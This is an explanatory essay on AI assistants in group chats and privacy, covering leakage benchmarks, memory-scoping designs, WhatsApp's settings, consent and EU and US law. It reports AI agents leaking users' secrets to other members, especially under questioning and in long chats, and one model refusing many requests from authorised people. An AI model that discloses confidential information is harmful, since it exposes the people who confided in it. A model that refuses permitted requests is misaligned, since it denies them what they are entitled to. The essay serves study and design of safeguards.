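Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that the standard training format has a single "user" role. When several people talk to a model, the software usually puts all their messages under that role, with each person's name in the text. The model has to work out from the names who said what, and its training has mostly rewarded it for satisfying one person.

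### The birthday party test

Wang and Jiang, of Carnegie Mellon University, tested something close to Dan's case in AgentSocialBench, a set of 352 invented scenarios published in April 2026. In one, four relatives are planning a birthday party, and one doesn't want the others to know he has lost his job. Each relative has an AI agent that writes on their behalf and can post to the whole group or send a private message. Unlike a shared assistant, each agent starts with only its own user's secrets.

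Twenty-eight of the scenarios are group chats with three to six people in each. The others include job applicants whose agents compete for a post, and one person's health agent passing information to the agent that runs their social life. The invented people have profiles covering their health, money, work and relationships, and the researchers rated how sensitive each part was from one to five.

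Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the conversations and graded what happened to each secret. An agent that asks for a low-key party has leaked nothing. If it says that its user's budget is a concern, it has leaked the secret partly, because the others could infer the rest. Saying that he lost his job and the party has to be cheap is a full leak. For group chats, the score is

leak rate = (pairs of secret and recipient with a partial or full leak) / (all such pairs)

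In a group of four, one member's secret counts as three pairs, each matching the secret with one of the other members. The agent leaks all three pairs if it posts the secret to the group, and one if it tells a single member privately.

Wang and Jiang tested eight models. The table shows each model's leak rate in group chats when the agents had no privacy rules, and the share of tasks it completed across all the scenarios.

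| Model | Leak rate in group chats | Tasks completed, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 20% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 18% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 87% |

The margins of error are three or four percentage points, so the differences among the best few models mean little. Newer models have replaced at least the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen versions. In the group chats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks and had one of the lower leak rates, so completing more tasks didn't obviously require leaking more.

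When one person's own agents had to pass information between parts of that person's life, they leaked between 40% and 67% of the secrets, more than agents in group chats did. Agents competing for a job leaked only 8% to 10% of their own user's secrets. Agents seem to protect secrets better from a rival than from a colleague, which is a concern for a group of friends.

The prompt in the starting condition told agents to share "whatever information is relevant and useful", although Wang and Jiang describe that condition as giving no privacy guidance. An assistant without that encouragement might leak less.

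### Do privacy instructions help?

Wang and Jiang then gave the agents lists of facts they must not share, along with vaguer phrases they could use instead, such as "has some health considerations". The strictest version added rules about which subjects to keep apart and a checklist to use before sharing anything.

With these instructions, 77% to 93% of the secrets that agents had fully revealed without them leaked only partly or not at all. But 10% to 20% of the secrets that agents had previously kept now leaked partly. Agents that would have said nothing about someone's health used the approved phrase, which revealed that there was something to know.

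The overall leak rate rose from 11% to 13% across all the scenarios with three or more people, but fell from 36% to 32% in scenarios with two parties. The averages for three or more people are lower than the group-chat rates because they include settings with very few leaks. Wang and Jiang call the unwanted effect the *abstraction paradox*, and suggest that telling an agent to avoid a subject altogether may work better than giving it a polite way to bring the subject up.

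The increase is small, and some of it may come from the grading. Wang and Jiang write in one appendix that the judge didn't see the list of approved phrases, but in another that it used those phrases to tell acceptable sharing from leaks. If the first account is right, the judge could have marked agents down for using phrases their instructions allowed. The overall rate also counts a vague hint the same as a full disclosure. Dan would much rather the assistant called his budget a concern than announced that he had been sacked, so the instructions would probably be an improvement for him.

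In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits from instructions but also a clear drawback. They wrote 562 work chats with a language model's help and had an assistant speak for one member of a team of 20. The assistant's notes about that person mixed private facts, such as an illness or immigration problem, with preferences that would help it answer, such as avoiding extra work. Each chat ended with a colleague's question. An answer counted as a leak if it stated or clearly implied the private fact, and as useful if it took account of at least one preference.

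| Instructions | GPT-5.5: leaks | GPT-5.5: useful answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro: leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about privacy | 49% | 82% | 39% | 75% |
| Strict privacy instructions | 9% | 66% | 9% | 66% |
| Step-by-step privacy check | 13% | 72% | 18% | 74% |

With strict instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked in about one answer in eleven, and the share of useful answers fell by 16 percentage points. The step-by-step check gave Gemini a much better trade-off, halving its leaks with almost no loss of usefulness. The check makes the model write more before it answers, which takes time and money. OpenAI and Google have replaced both models with newer ones.

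Ruzzetti and colleagues also compared group chats with private ones, this time with a note telling the assistant who shouldn't learn the secret. GPT-5.5 leaked the secret 14% of the time when one colleague would see the answer and 27% when the whole group would. The rates for Gemini were 10% and 23%. In a group, the assistant has to decide whether each reader may learn each secret, so with K secrets and N readers it must get K × N decisions right.

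To find out why models leaked secrets, the researchers asked them simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was taking part and who already knew the secret. Small models often lost track of the people, but the strongest models usually didn't. Many of the strongest models' leaks happened in chats where they had answered all the simpler questions correctly, including whether it was appropriate to tell the group. Since they could apparently already tell when sharing was inappropriate, a longer explanation of the rules may not help much.

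The small models did worst overall. Without privacy instructions, Llama and Qwen models with between four and fourteen billion parameters leaked in 58% to 69% of the chats. This matters for encrypted messaging because these models are closer to the size that can run on a phone. On-device processing, which Knodel and colleagues prefer, is the best way to keep Dan's messages from a company, but a small model with access to his secret may be more likely to reveal it to Alice. Ruzzetti and colleagues didn't test Apple's model or the one WhatsApp uses, and a phone could still block the model's access to the secret.

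Both tests use invented people and count disclosures that some real friends wouldn't mind. The results from office chats may also not apply to a family group. The tests are good evidence that models given a secret often reveal it, but they can't show how often a particular app would do so.

### One assistant, several people

Yang and colleagues tested AI models as assistants that answer to several people at once. In one scenario, the assistant guards a company's salary records. The head of human resources is allowed to see them but an engineer is not, and both ask questions. Some people without permission lie about who they are. The researchers scored each model out of 100 on privacy, for refusing people without permission, and on usefulness, for helping people with it.

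GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, because it often failed to help people who had permission. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for usefulness (84.1) but lower for privacy (91.1). GLM-5.3, an open model, did well on both, with 98.1 and 92.9. Some of the 26 models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are long out of date.

Some models also became less reliable as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. A single-question test would therefore make it look safer than it is in a long chat.

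An older study, *MAGPIE* (2025), found that questions from others greatly increased leaks. It put agents in a group chat with explicit privacy instructions and counted only word-for-word leaks. GPT-4o leaked private information in 16% of cases when the agents didn't ask each other for any, and in 60% when they did. These rates are mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But Alice would naturally respond to the campsite by asking "Why so cheap?", and Dan's secret would be most at risk at that point.

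The salary test is easier than Dan's case in one way, because the model has a list of who may see what. Friends rely on each other to know, without such a list, that someone who mentions a job loss in private doesn't want it in the group chat.

### Training a model to be discreet

Better training could help models track who is speaking and what each person may know. For example, developers could replace the single user role with a separate role for each person. They could also reward models for keeping secrets, which Wang and Jiang suggest as a direction for future research. GLM-5.3's scores suggest that a model can be discreet without refusing too much, but they don't show which part of its training was responsible.

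According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning a model to be more helpful may also make it bring up private facts where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The researchers measured this with CIMemories, a test that gives a model facts about an invented person and a task, such as writing to a landlord. For each task, every fact is labeled as appropriate or inappropriate to share.

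*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the test's creators released it with many labels missing, and that some of its facts make sense only when read together. The risk is still plausible, because a company that rewards an assistant for using its memory also teaches it to mention what it remembers. Training an assistant to hold back what it remembers may produce a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which kept nearly all the salary secrets but often failed to share them with people entitled to see them.

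### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

A model can't repeat something it has never seen. Liu proposes sorting memories before the model reads them, using a rule about who was present. When someone tells the assistant a fact F, the software records everyone in that conversation as its audience, Aud(F). Later, if the people in the current chat are V, the model may see the fact only if

V ⊆ Aud(F)

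so everyone who will read the answer must have been in the audience when the software recorded the fact. Suppose Dan has a personal agent that works this way.

| What the agent recorded | Who was there | Dan alone | Dan and Carol | The whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan has lost his job | Dan | Yes | No | No |
| Dan is thinking of moving to Leeds | Dan and Carol | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bob has a scan on Friday | All four | Yes | Yes | Yes |

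(The last three columns show whether the agent can use the fact in that chat.)

The agent can use more of what it remembers when the audience is smaller. This is better than labelling each memory with a user's name, which couldn't distinguish what Dan said alone from what he said in front of everyone. It also gives Dan more than separating chats completely, as ChatGPT's group chats did, because his agent can still remind him privately about something the group discussed.

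If the software can't tell who is in a chat, it allows only public facts, because anyone might be there. A search for a forbidden fact gives the same result as a search for one that doesn't exist, so the agent's refusal doesn't reveal that a secret exists. The rule also limits the harm a malicious member can do by planting a false memory. The agent might still repeat it to people who were there when it was planted, but never to anyone else.

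In 79 invented scenarios, Liu's system never showed the model a forbidden fact. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the rule. The test mainly checked that the program applied the rule correctly. The work is a workshop paper by one researcher, and the system relies on the messaging service to report accurately who is in each chat.

The main drawback is that the agent plans the trip without knowing about Dan's job. It might suggest the expensive hotel, and Dan would have to object or invent an excuse. The rule can also block facts that everyone knows. If Dan tells Alice, Bob and Carol separately, with his agent in each of the three chats, the agent still can't mention his job in the group, because none of the chats where it recorded the news included all four of them. Liu deliberately accepts this because working out what people have probably told each other would bring back the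 kind of guesswork the rule avoids.

New members cause a similar problem. If Erin joins the group, she wasn't in the audience for anything the others said before, so the agent loses access to all its non-public memories of the group whenever she is present. It should withhold Bob's scan from her, but withholding the restaurant booking is annoying. If a sentence in a summary combines facts from several conversations, the software can't tell which parts Erin may see, so it withholds the whole summary from everyone except the agent's owner.

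The rule protects the people who took part in a conversation, but not necessarily the people it was about. If Carol and Dan discuss Bob's illness with the agent, it can bring the subject up with them again, but not when Bob is there. Bob therefore can't find out what the agent has recorded about him. By the standard of contextual integrity, it also matters whether Bob would have wanted them to discuss his illness with an agent at all, which a list of who was present doesn't show.

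For Dan's trip, it is probably best to keep his private chat separate and let him decide what to share. His agent could ask him privately whether to give the group an upper limit of £100 a person. The others would learn that the trip has a limit and might wonder why, but Dan would have chosen to reveal that much. He would have to answer one extra question, which seems reasonable if it lets him keep his news private until he is ready to share it.

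## What say do the other members of a chat have?

Dan can keep his news private by choosing what his agent shares. Bob has less control over his message about the scan, because it is already on Carol's phone and she decides whether to summarise it. None of his own account settings can stop her. He can only change Advanced Chat Privacy, a setting that applies to the whole chat.

### Advanced Chat Privacy

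When Advanced Chat Privacy is on, members can't export the chat, automatically save its photos and videos to their phones, or use its messages for AI features, according to WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025). WhatsApp recommends the setting for groups that discuss something sensitive but whose members don't all know each other well, such as a health support group.

According to a personal blog post, *WhatsApp has an Advanced privacy mode they launched in Apr 2025*, members of a chat with Advanced Chat Privacy on can no longer ask Meta AI questions or use it to create images or get summaries. Side Chat didn't work in these chats either when WhatsApp began testing it. But WhatsApp's announcement doesn't name the blocked features, and EFF's *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does* (2025) mentions only "certain AI features". It is unclear, for example, whether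 Carol could still use Writing Help to polish her own draft, which needn't involve anyone else's messages.

Advanced Chat Privacy is off by default, and people have to switch it on for each chat. It then applies to all messages in that chat, according to WhatsApp's help pages, quoted in iDownloadBlog's *How to block others from exporting your WhatsApp chats and media*. That presumably includes messages Bob sent earlier, but the setting can't take back anything a member has already given the assistant.

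By default, anyone in a group can switch the setting on or off, and WhatsApp notifies everyone in the chat each time. An administrator can limit this control to administrators by removing other members' permission to edit group settings. EFF thinks WhatsApp should make administrators decide about this permission before they start a new chat. When EFF described the setting in September 2025, neither person in a one-to-one chat could lock it, so both had to agree to leave it on.

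Suppose Bob switches the setting on before telling the group about his scan. A month later, Carol switches it off to get a summary. Bob gets a notice and can switch it back on, but until he does, the assistant can presumably use his old message, even though he wrote it when the setting was on. It would be fairer if each message kept the protection it had when it was sent.

The setting also can't stop anyone from taking a screenshot or forwarding a message, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp announced the Advanced Chat Privacy feature as enhanced protection*. It doesn't affect other companies' software, such as the ChatGPT plugin for Macs. Meta AI also stays in the app, and heise online says nobody can remove it.

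The News International reported complaints that mentions are disappearing from groups. If they are, the setting will matter mostly for the private features, which others can use without Bob seeing. The setting's rules may also change as WhatsApp replaces it with Restricted Chat.

In its announcement of message summaries, WhatsApp says that people should always be in control of their experience, and that they can use Advanced Chat Privacy to choose which chats to share for AI features. This is fairly accurate for Carol. Bob has the same setting, but Carol can reverse his choice. The blog post cynically suggests that if people complain about AI, Meta can say that users gave permission when asked. That would be a poor defence, because a group whose members have never opened the setting hasn't agreed to anything.

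### What counts as consent

Knodel and colleagues recommend the opposite default, with AI features in encrypted apps generally off until a user switches them on, so that people who do nothing keep the encryption they had before. WhatsApp's summaries meet this standard for Carol. Apple Intelligence met it until iOS 18.3, when Apple turned the feature on by default. Knodel and colleagues count that change as a violation.

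They also want consent to be informed. Someone who agrees to use a messaging app hasn't agreed to use its assistant, so the company should ask about each feature separately. The request should state exactly which data the feature uses, whether end-to-end encryption or an enclave protects it, and how groups differ from individual chats. The company should ask separately for permission to train on the data. By this standard, WhatsApp should have asked Writing Help's users again when it began using the conversation as well as their own drafts.

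Knodel and colleagues also argue that companies should ask people to renew their consent from time to time, because their circumstances change, and should make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. But if Meta has already trained a model on a message Carol shared, neither she nor Bob can remove it by withdrawing consent. Knodel and colleagues want companies to explain this clearly.

Each of these recommendations is sensible, but together they could produce a lot of consent requests. If four features each needed every member's consent once a year, someone in ten groups would get forty requests a year. Knodel and colleagues acknowledge that people tire of such requests and stop thinking about them, but still regard consent as the main legal tool available for giving users more control.

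The paper recommends group consent but doesn't explain how a group should give it. Knodel and colleagues point out that the law treats consent as an individual's permission, which one person usually can't give for another. This doesn't fit a chat, which contains information about several people at once. They compare chat data to genetic data, which reveals something about a person's whole family.

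Linnet Taylor and Luciano Floridi argue that only the subject of the data can give informed consent, so if the subject is a group, the consent of individuals is meaningless. This is hard to apply to an ethnic group, which can't meet to decide anything. It is much easier to apply to a group chat, because the chat has a list of members and WhatsApp could ask all of them for consent.

Julie Cohen makes a broader argument that a loss of privacy can damage society as well as the people whose data is involved. Her example is personalised search results, which can give citizens such different pictures of the world that they find it harder to compromise. On this view, even the agreement of all four friends might not be enough, because habits formed in many chats could make people everywhere speak less freely.

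Daniel Solove argues that people rarely understand what they agree to, and he proposes treating their consent as *murky consent*. A company could still rely on it, but would owe them duties to be loyal, to avoid thwarting their reasonable expectations and to avoid unreasonable risks. Carol's tap on "Summarize privately" is a good example of murky consent, since she hasn't read the messages she is sending. Bob hasn't given even murky consent, so the duty about expectations would help him only if Meta owed it to everyone whose messages it processed, not just to the person who tapped the button.

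### Four rules for twenty people

WhatsApp could leave the decision to use the assistant to the member who calls it, an administrator, or the whole group, or it could let any member veto it. Who decides matters little among four close friends who can talk it over, but much more in a group of twenty.

Suppose each of the twenty has a 5% chance of calling the assistant, independently of the others. (This figure and the others in this example are invented.) The chance that at least one of them calls it is

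1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If each member instead has a 5% chance of objecting and any member can veto the assistant, the same calculation applies, and someone will block it in about 64% of groups. On average, one person in twenty wants to use the assistant and one wants to keep it out, and either rule lets one person decide for the other nineteen.

The rule matters only in groups that contain both kinds of people. If nobody both calls the assistant and objects to it, 90% of people do neither, and the share of groups with at least one of each is

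1 − 2 × 0.95^20 + 0.9^20 ≈ 40%

In the other 60%, either nobody wants the assistant or nobody minds it, so a veto would leave nobody worse off. Requiring everyone to agree is stricter than allowing a veto, because people who don't care may never answer. If a tenth of those who have no objection fail to reply, only about 4% of groups will get everyone's agreement.

| Rule | Who can keep the assistant out | Groups of 20 in which it is blocked | Main drawback |
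|---|---|---|---|
| The invoking member decides | Nobody else | 0% | One enthusiast can share everyone's messages |
| An administrator decides | The administrator | 5% | The other nineteen have no say |
| Any member can veto | Every member | 64% | One objector can take the feature away from everyone |
| All must agree | Every member, including those who don't reply | 64% if everyone replies; 96% if a tenth of the others don't | Indifference has the same effect as refusal |

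(The third column assumes a 5% chance of objecting and one administrator.)

WhatsApp currently follows the first rule when Advanced Chat Privacy is off, and the second when an administrator has locked the setting. If nobody has locked it, whoever changed it last decides. WhatsApp could give members a veto by letting only the person who turned the setting on turn it off again.

These percentages depend heavily on people deciding independently whether to object. Friends tend to resemble each other, and a support group for a serious illness probably has far more objectors than a group that shares football scores. Suppose all the objectors are in a tenth of the groups, where each member has a 50% chance of objecting. The average is still 5%, but a veto now blocks the assistant in only about 10% of groups. In most of those groups many people object, which makes the veto look much more reasonable.

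Members also influence each other. After one person mentions Meta AI, others may try it, and one complaint may encourage another. Some people will keep quiet because they don't want to seem difficult, so counting objections could miss many people who mind.

Time matters too, because members can object once and for all but can call the assistant every week. If each member has a 5% chance of calling it in any given week, someone will do so within four weeks in 98% of groups. This overstates the problem somewhat, since the same enthusiast probably makes most of the calls.

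The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the numbers. If a veto wrongly blocks the assistant, Carol has to read forty messages herself, but if her choice wrongly lets it in, Bob can't undo the disclosure. That favours a veto for most groups. In some, though, a member who reads slowly or is still learning the group's language may need summaries to keep up, and with a veto one nervous member could take them away.

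### What administrators think

Letting administrators decide avoids having to ask everyone, but some administrators don't want to make the decision. Nayak, Shahid and colleagues interviewed 20 WhatsApp group administrators in India for *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026). Thirteen were men and seven were women, all between 20 and 40 with at least some college education. Eleven ran informal groups of friends or family, four ran university groups, and the rest ran groups such as a neighbourhood association and a support group for people with albinism.

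In video interviews of about an hour, each person first used Meta AI to write rules for their group. The researchers then showed them mock-ups of features that WhatsApp didn't have. The first prompted the administrator to give Meta AI access to the group's messages so that it could suggest rules based on them. Later screens showed Meta AI reporting problem messages and summarising rule violations each week. Nobody shared real group messages with the researchers or entered them into the mock-ups.

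Administrators of large, formal groups were open to giving access under some conditions, since their members mostly discussed things like exams and assignments, but many felt they had no right to grant it on their own. Several wanted explicit consent from members, who could later withdraw it. Some wanted access to be temporary or reversible, so they could stop it during an election or an emotional discussion.

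Almost all the administrators strongly opposed sharing messages about health or political views, or private details such as home addresses, with the assistant. They were much happier to share links to news articles and videos. So most of them would presumably have kept Bob's news about his scan from the assistant, even if they had let it read the rest of the chat. One who ran a neighbourhood group said he would worry less if all the processing happened on his own device.

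The interviews by Nayak and colleagues are better evidence of why administrators hesitate than of how many do. The researchers don't report how many people they mean by "many". They describe the reluctance while discussing large, formal groups, and only four of the groups in the study were formal, so the finding may rest on a handful of people. They recruited participants through social media and their own acquaintances. People reacting to a mock-up may also be more careful than they would be with a convenient button, and the imagined assistant monitored the group continuously, which is more intrusive than an occasional summary.

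They also show that administrators may not be paying attention. One woman who ran a group for buying beauty products said she didn't regularly check its general chat. She had casually added an account with an unknown foreign number, which then posted what looked like a bot's message. Members worried about their order data and asked her to find out who it was. If WhatsApp left the choice to administrators, it would be relying on people like her.

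### What members think

Surveys of ordinary members are harder to find. In *Bot Among Us*, Chou, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 374 people online in October 2024 about chatbots in their group chats, and about two-thirds answered about WhatsApp. The bots were made by outside developers and did not include Meta AI.

Only 41.7% correctly identified which messages such bots could read. Many of those who got it wrong thought a bot received only the messages it needed to do its job. Meta says roughly the same about its own assistant, so these people might have been closer to the truth about Meta AI.

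The researchers then told participants what the bots could actually read, and the share who agreed that bots with access to users' data would raise their privacy concerns rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. About 68% said they would avoid sensitive or controversial topics if a bot was present. These three figures exclude people who answered about Discord, because the survey had described Discord's bots misleadingly. If people do what they said, having an assistant in a chat will keep them from writing some messages. Bob, for example, might not have told his friends about his scan, and they wouldn't have known to bring him dinner.

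Asked what bots should be allowed to read, 41.6% of the survey's respondents chose only the messages needed for the bot's normal operation, 31.1% chose only messages that mention it, and 14.5% were content for it to read everything. In their written answers, some complained that they couldn't avoid bots if they wanted to take part in a group. Chou and colleagues conclude that members expect mutual consent before anyone adds a bot, though on all five platforms an administrator could add one without asking.

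Stated preferences can be a poor guide to what people do, and 42.3% said they would keep using chatbots after learning about the risks. The survey also included only people who had already seen or used a bot in a messaging app. Still, it is better evidence than a language model's guess. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used this survey and four others to test whether language models could predict individuals' privacy choices. The best model matched their real answers about 40% of the time. An assistant that guessed whether Bob would mind, instead of asking him, would often be wrong.

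Chou and colleagues think consulting the whole group would be ideal but is rarely practical. They recommend telling every member when someone adds a bot, explaining what it can read, and letting people raise concerns or opt out of data collection. When summarizing a chat, Carol's phone could leave out messages from anyone who had opted out, so that everyone else could still use the feature.

Knodel and colleagues describe one proposal, from August Bourgeus and Laurens Vandercruysse, for semi-automated consent, in which people set their preferences once and use them throughout their online lives. WhatsApp could apply Bob's preference whenever he joined a chat, so he wouldn't have to make the same choice in every group.

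Individual opt-outs are awkward because one member's messages often repeat or depend on another's. Suppose Bob opts out. If Alice replies, "Good luck with the scan, Bob," the assistant can still learn his news from her. And if its summary leaves out Bob's message saying he can't come on Friday, Carol may count him in when she books a table. The assistant would at least have to note in the summary that some messages were missing.

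### Hasn't Carol always been free to share?

Some people would say that Bob doesn't need a veto. He sent his message to three friends, and each of them could show it to someone else. Nobody expects Carol to ask the group's permission before telling her sister that Bob is ill. One person in the survey wrote that they assume anything they tell a group can become public knowledge, so they share only what they are happy for people to know. WhatsApp describes end-to-end encryption as letting only the sender and recipient see, listen to or "share" a message, which implies that recipients could always share what they received.

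If Bob had complete control over a message after sending it, he could forbid Carol to discuss it with anyone, and she couldn't ask her sister how to support a friend with cancer. That is a good argument against giving him such control. A consent rule for assistants could also seem odd if it required Carol to get permission before sending the message to a machine that doesn't keep it, but not before telling a person who will remember it.

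But Bob decides what to tell the group partly by judging how likely his friends are to pass it on, and a built-in AI feature makes that more likely. Suppose he writes to a group of twenty, and each of the other nineteen has a 0.1% chance of copying his message into a chatbot by hand. The chance that at least one of them does is about 2%. If a summary button raises each person's chance of sharing the message with an AI to 5%, the chance that at least one does rises to about 62%. (These figures are invented too.) His friends are as free to share as before, but Bob can no longer assume that almost none of them will. Knowing them well doesn't help much either, because even a trustworthy friend may not think of asking for a summary as sharing.

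The default setting has a similar effect. If the assistant is off by default, a member has to turn it on, and the others may reasonably expect that most people won't. If the company turns it on for everyone, they can no longer expect that, even though no member has decided anything. The company is responsible for that change in a way that it isn't responsible for Carol's conversation with her sister.

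Expectations can change. Bob may one day be no more surprised by an assistant than by a screenshot, but by then he might have stopped telling the group about his health.

WhatsApp already accepts part of this reasoning. Its Advanced Chat Privacy setting removes the export button, even though members can still take screenshots. That restriction makes sense only if it is worth making some kinds of sharing harder without making them impossible. The same reasoning supports keeping the assistant away from other people's messages until the group has had a chance to object. Carol could still ask it about restaurants in her own words and talk to her sister. She could get everyone's agreement with a single message in a group of four, but probably not in a neighbourhood group of four hundred, where a notice and an individual opt-out are more realistic than a vote.

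## What does the law require?

Suppose Carol has the assistant summarise the group's forty messages, including Bob's about his scan, and nobody else has agreed to it. If the friends live in Paris, the main question is what legal duties the company behind the assistant has to Bob, whereas in Los Angeles it is whether that company counts as an eavesdropper. No court in either place appears to have ruled on a summary button in an encrypted chat, so lawyers have to argue from older rules about phone taps and personal data, and from recent lawsuits over AI tools that listen to calls and meetings.

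### Paris: the consent of "the users concerned"

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, has covered internet messaging services such as WhatsApp since December 2020. Under Article 5(1), member states must prohibit anyone other than the users from tapping, storing or otherwise intercepting communications "without the consent of the users concerned". The plural "users" suggests that one person's consent isn't enough. Bob has a good claim to be a user concerned because he wrote one of the messages, and Carol can't consent for him.

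Meta could reply that Carol is a user too, and that it only carries out her request. It could also argue that interception means obtaining a message in transit, whereas Carol's phone had already received and decrypted all forty messages. The second argument seems stronger, but the article also mentions storage and "surveillance", neither of which has to happen in transit.

Article 5(3) of the same directive, better known as the cookie rule, covers reading information stored on someone's device. It requires consent only from the device's user, here Carol, and she doesn't need to consent when the access is strictly necessary for a service she has explicitly requested.

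EU lawmakers came close to settling the matter. In 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive. The version national governments agreed on in 2021 would have let a company process messages for one user's purely individual use with only that user's consent, provided this didn't adversely affect anyone else's rights and interests. Carol's summary fits that description quite well. But the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, so it never became law.

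France's communications code is stricter. It bans automated analysis of online correspondence for advertising, statistics or improving the service, unless the user expressly consents at least once a year. A summary might count as improving Carol's service, and Meta would then need that yearly consent from her. The code refers to "the user" in the singular, so it is unclear whether Bob must consent too.

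### Carol's exemption doesn't cover Meta

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Carol can therefore read, save or summarise her friends' messages without a legal reason for each. The EU's Court of Justice denied this exemption to a Swedish woman in 2003 because she had published details about her fellow church volunteers online, and to a Czech man in 2014 because his home security camera also filmed the street. Carol would probably lose the exemption too if she posted the summary publicly or ran the group for her employer.

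Carol's exemption doesn't extend to companies. The GDPR's introductory text states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. This makes sense, because the summary is a private matter for Carol but part of Meta's business.

Meta therefore needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing Bob's message. Three are realistic here:

| Legal basis | How it might apply to Bob's message |
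|---|---|
| Consent | Carol can consent for herself, but Bob hasn't agreed |
| Contract | Bob has a contract with WhatsApp, but WhatsApp can deliver his messages without summarising them for Carol |
| Legitimate interests | Meta may weigh its own and Carol's interests against Bob's, and he can object |

Legitimate interests is the most plausible basis, and the enclave helps Meta's case because it reduces the risk to Bob. His right to object is less useful, since he won't know that Carol has asked for a summary.

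Bob's message is also about his health. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. Explicit consent is, but Bob hasn't given it. Another exception covers information a person has "manifestly made public", which hardly describes a message to three friends. Read literally, the ban would cause trouble for almost any online service that processes what people write about each other, and regulators haven't generally enforced it that way. The ban is still probably Bob's strongest argument.

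### Can a company process what it can't read?

The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, including an automated one. Meta might argue that it isn't processing Bob's message because it can't read what happens in the enclave, but the definition doesn't mention reading. The GDPR places the main duties on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how the processing happens.

The Court of Justice has ruled that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data. In 2018 it held a German education company jointly responsible for the data Facebook collected through the company's fan page, though the company received only anonymous statistics. A month later it held the Jehovah's Witnesses community jointly responsible for notes its members took on people they visited, whether or not the community ever saw them.

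A more recent judgment gives Meta a possible argument. In September 2025, the court ruled that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't realistically find out whom it concerns. In that case, an EU agency had given the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. Two months after the ruling, the Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR. Meta could argue that if Deloitte may not have held personal data, a company that can't even read the text certainly doesn't hold any.

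The comparison with Deloitte is weak because Deloitte received comments without names, whereas the enclave receives Bob's words in full, possibly with his name, and runs software that Meta chose. Christakis and Swire call this arrangement "operator-blind processing", meaning that Meta still processes the data but gives up the ability to read it. Their term describes the situation well but isn't a legal category. Meta probably remains responsible for the processing, although no court has decided this for an enclave.

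Meta could also present itself as Carol's *processor*, a company that handles data only on someone else's instructions and has fewer duties. That position would be hard to defend, because Meta selects the model, writes the secret prompt and sets the safety rules.

If Meta is a controller, it has to explain the processing to people, have a legal basis and keep the data secure. Bob could also ask Meta for a copy of any data it holds about him from Carol's summary, but if the enclave works as promised, Meta would have nothing to send him.

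### The Irish regulator's open questions

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is Meta's lead GDPR regulator because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In March 2025, as Meta AI arrived in Europe, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said the regulator had been examining the assistant with its EU counterparts and still had "some open questions" about WhatsApp, according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission to keep Meta AI features under review*. WhatsApp replied that Meta AI can read only what people share with it. The regulator didn't say what the questions were and doesn't appear to have published the answers.

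The Data Protection Commission has written much more about training. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how Meta paused its plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts at the regulator's request, then made changes such as a simpler objection form and longer notice. Meta must also submit a report after completing a training run on European data. The regulator stresses that it "has not approved or found compliant" this use of people's data. It uses the same words about LinkedIn but, unlike with Meta, adds that the company's changes make further intervention unnecessary for now.

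None of this is a decision about Carol's summary. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024 but doesn't seem to have taken a public position on Meta AI in WhatsApp. Bob's complaint under the ePrivacy Directive wouldn't have to wait for the Irish regulator, because each country enforces that law itself.

### Los Angeles: one person's consent, or everyone's

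The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one participant agrees. Texas and New York have the same rule. California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and several other states require everyone's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, and the federal rule doesn't override their laws. So Carol's agreement alone might be enough in New York but not in Los Angeles.

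One-party consent doesn't protect an interception whose purpose is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), people suing AI companies argue that breaking California's privacy law is itself such a wrong, so the customer's consent doesn't count.

The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 prohibits reading a communication "in transit" without the consent of all parties (Section 631) and eavesdropping on or recording confidential ones (Section 632). A participant can't violate Section 631 by listening, because the others know the participant is there. Courts therefore have to decide whether an AI company is more like a participant's tape recorder or an outsider listening in.

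In 1975, a California court found that a man who recorded his own phone call and later played it to others hadn't broken Section 631. In 1985, the state's supreme court allowed a claim against someone who had secretly listened to a call at one participant's request. The court distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from sending it live to an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine.

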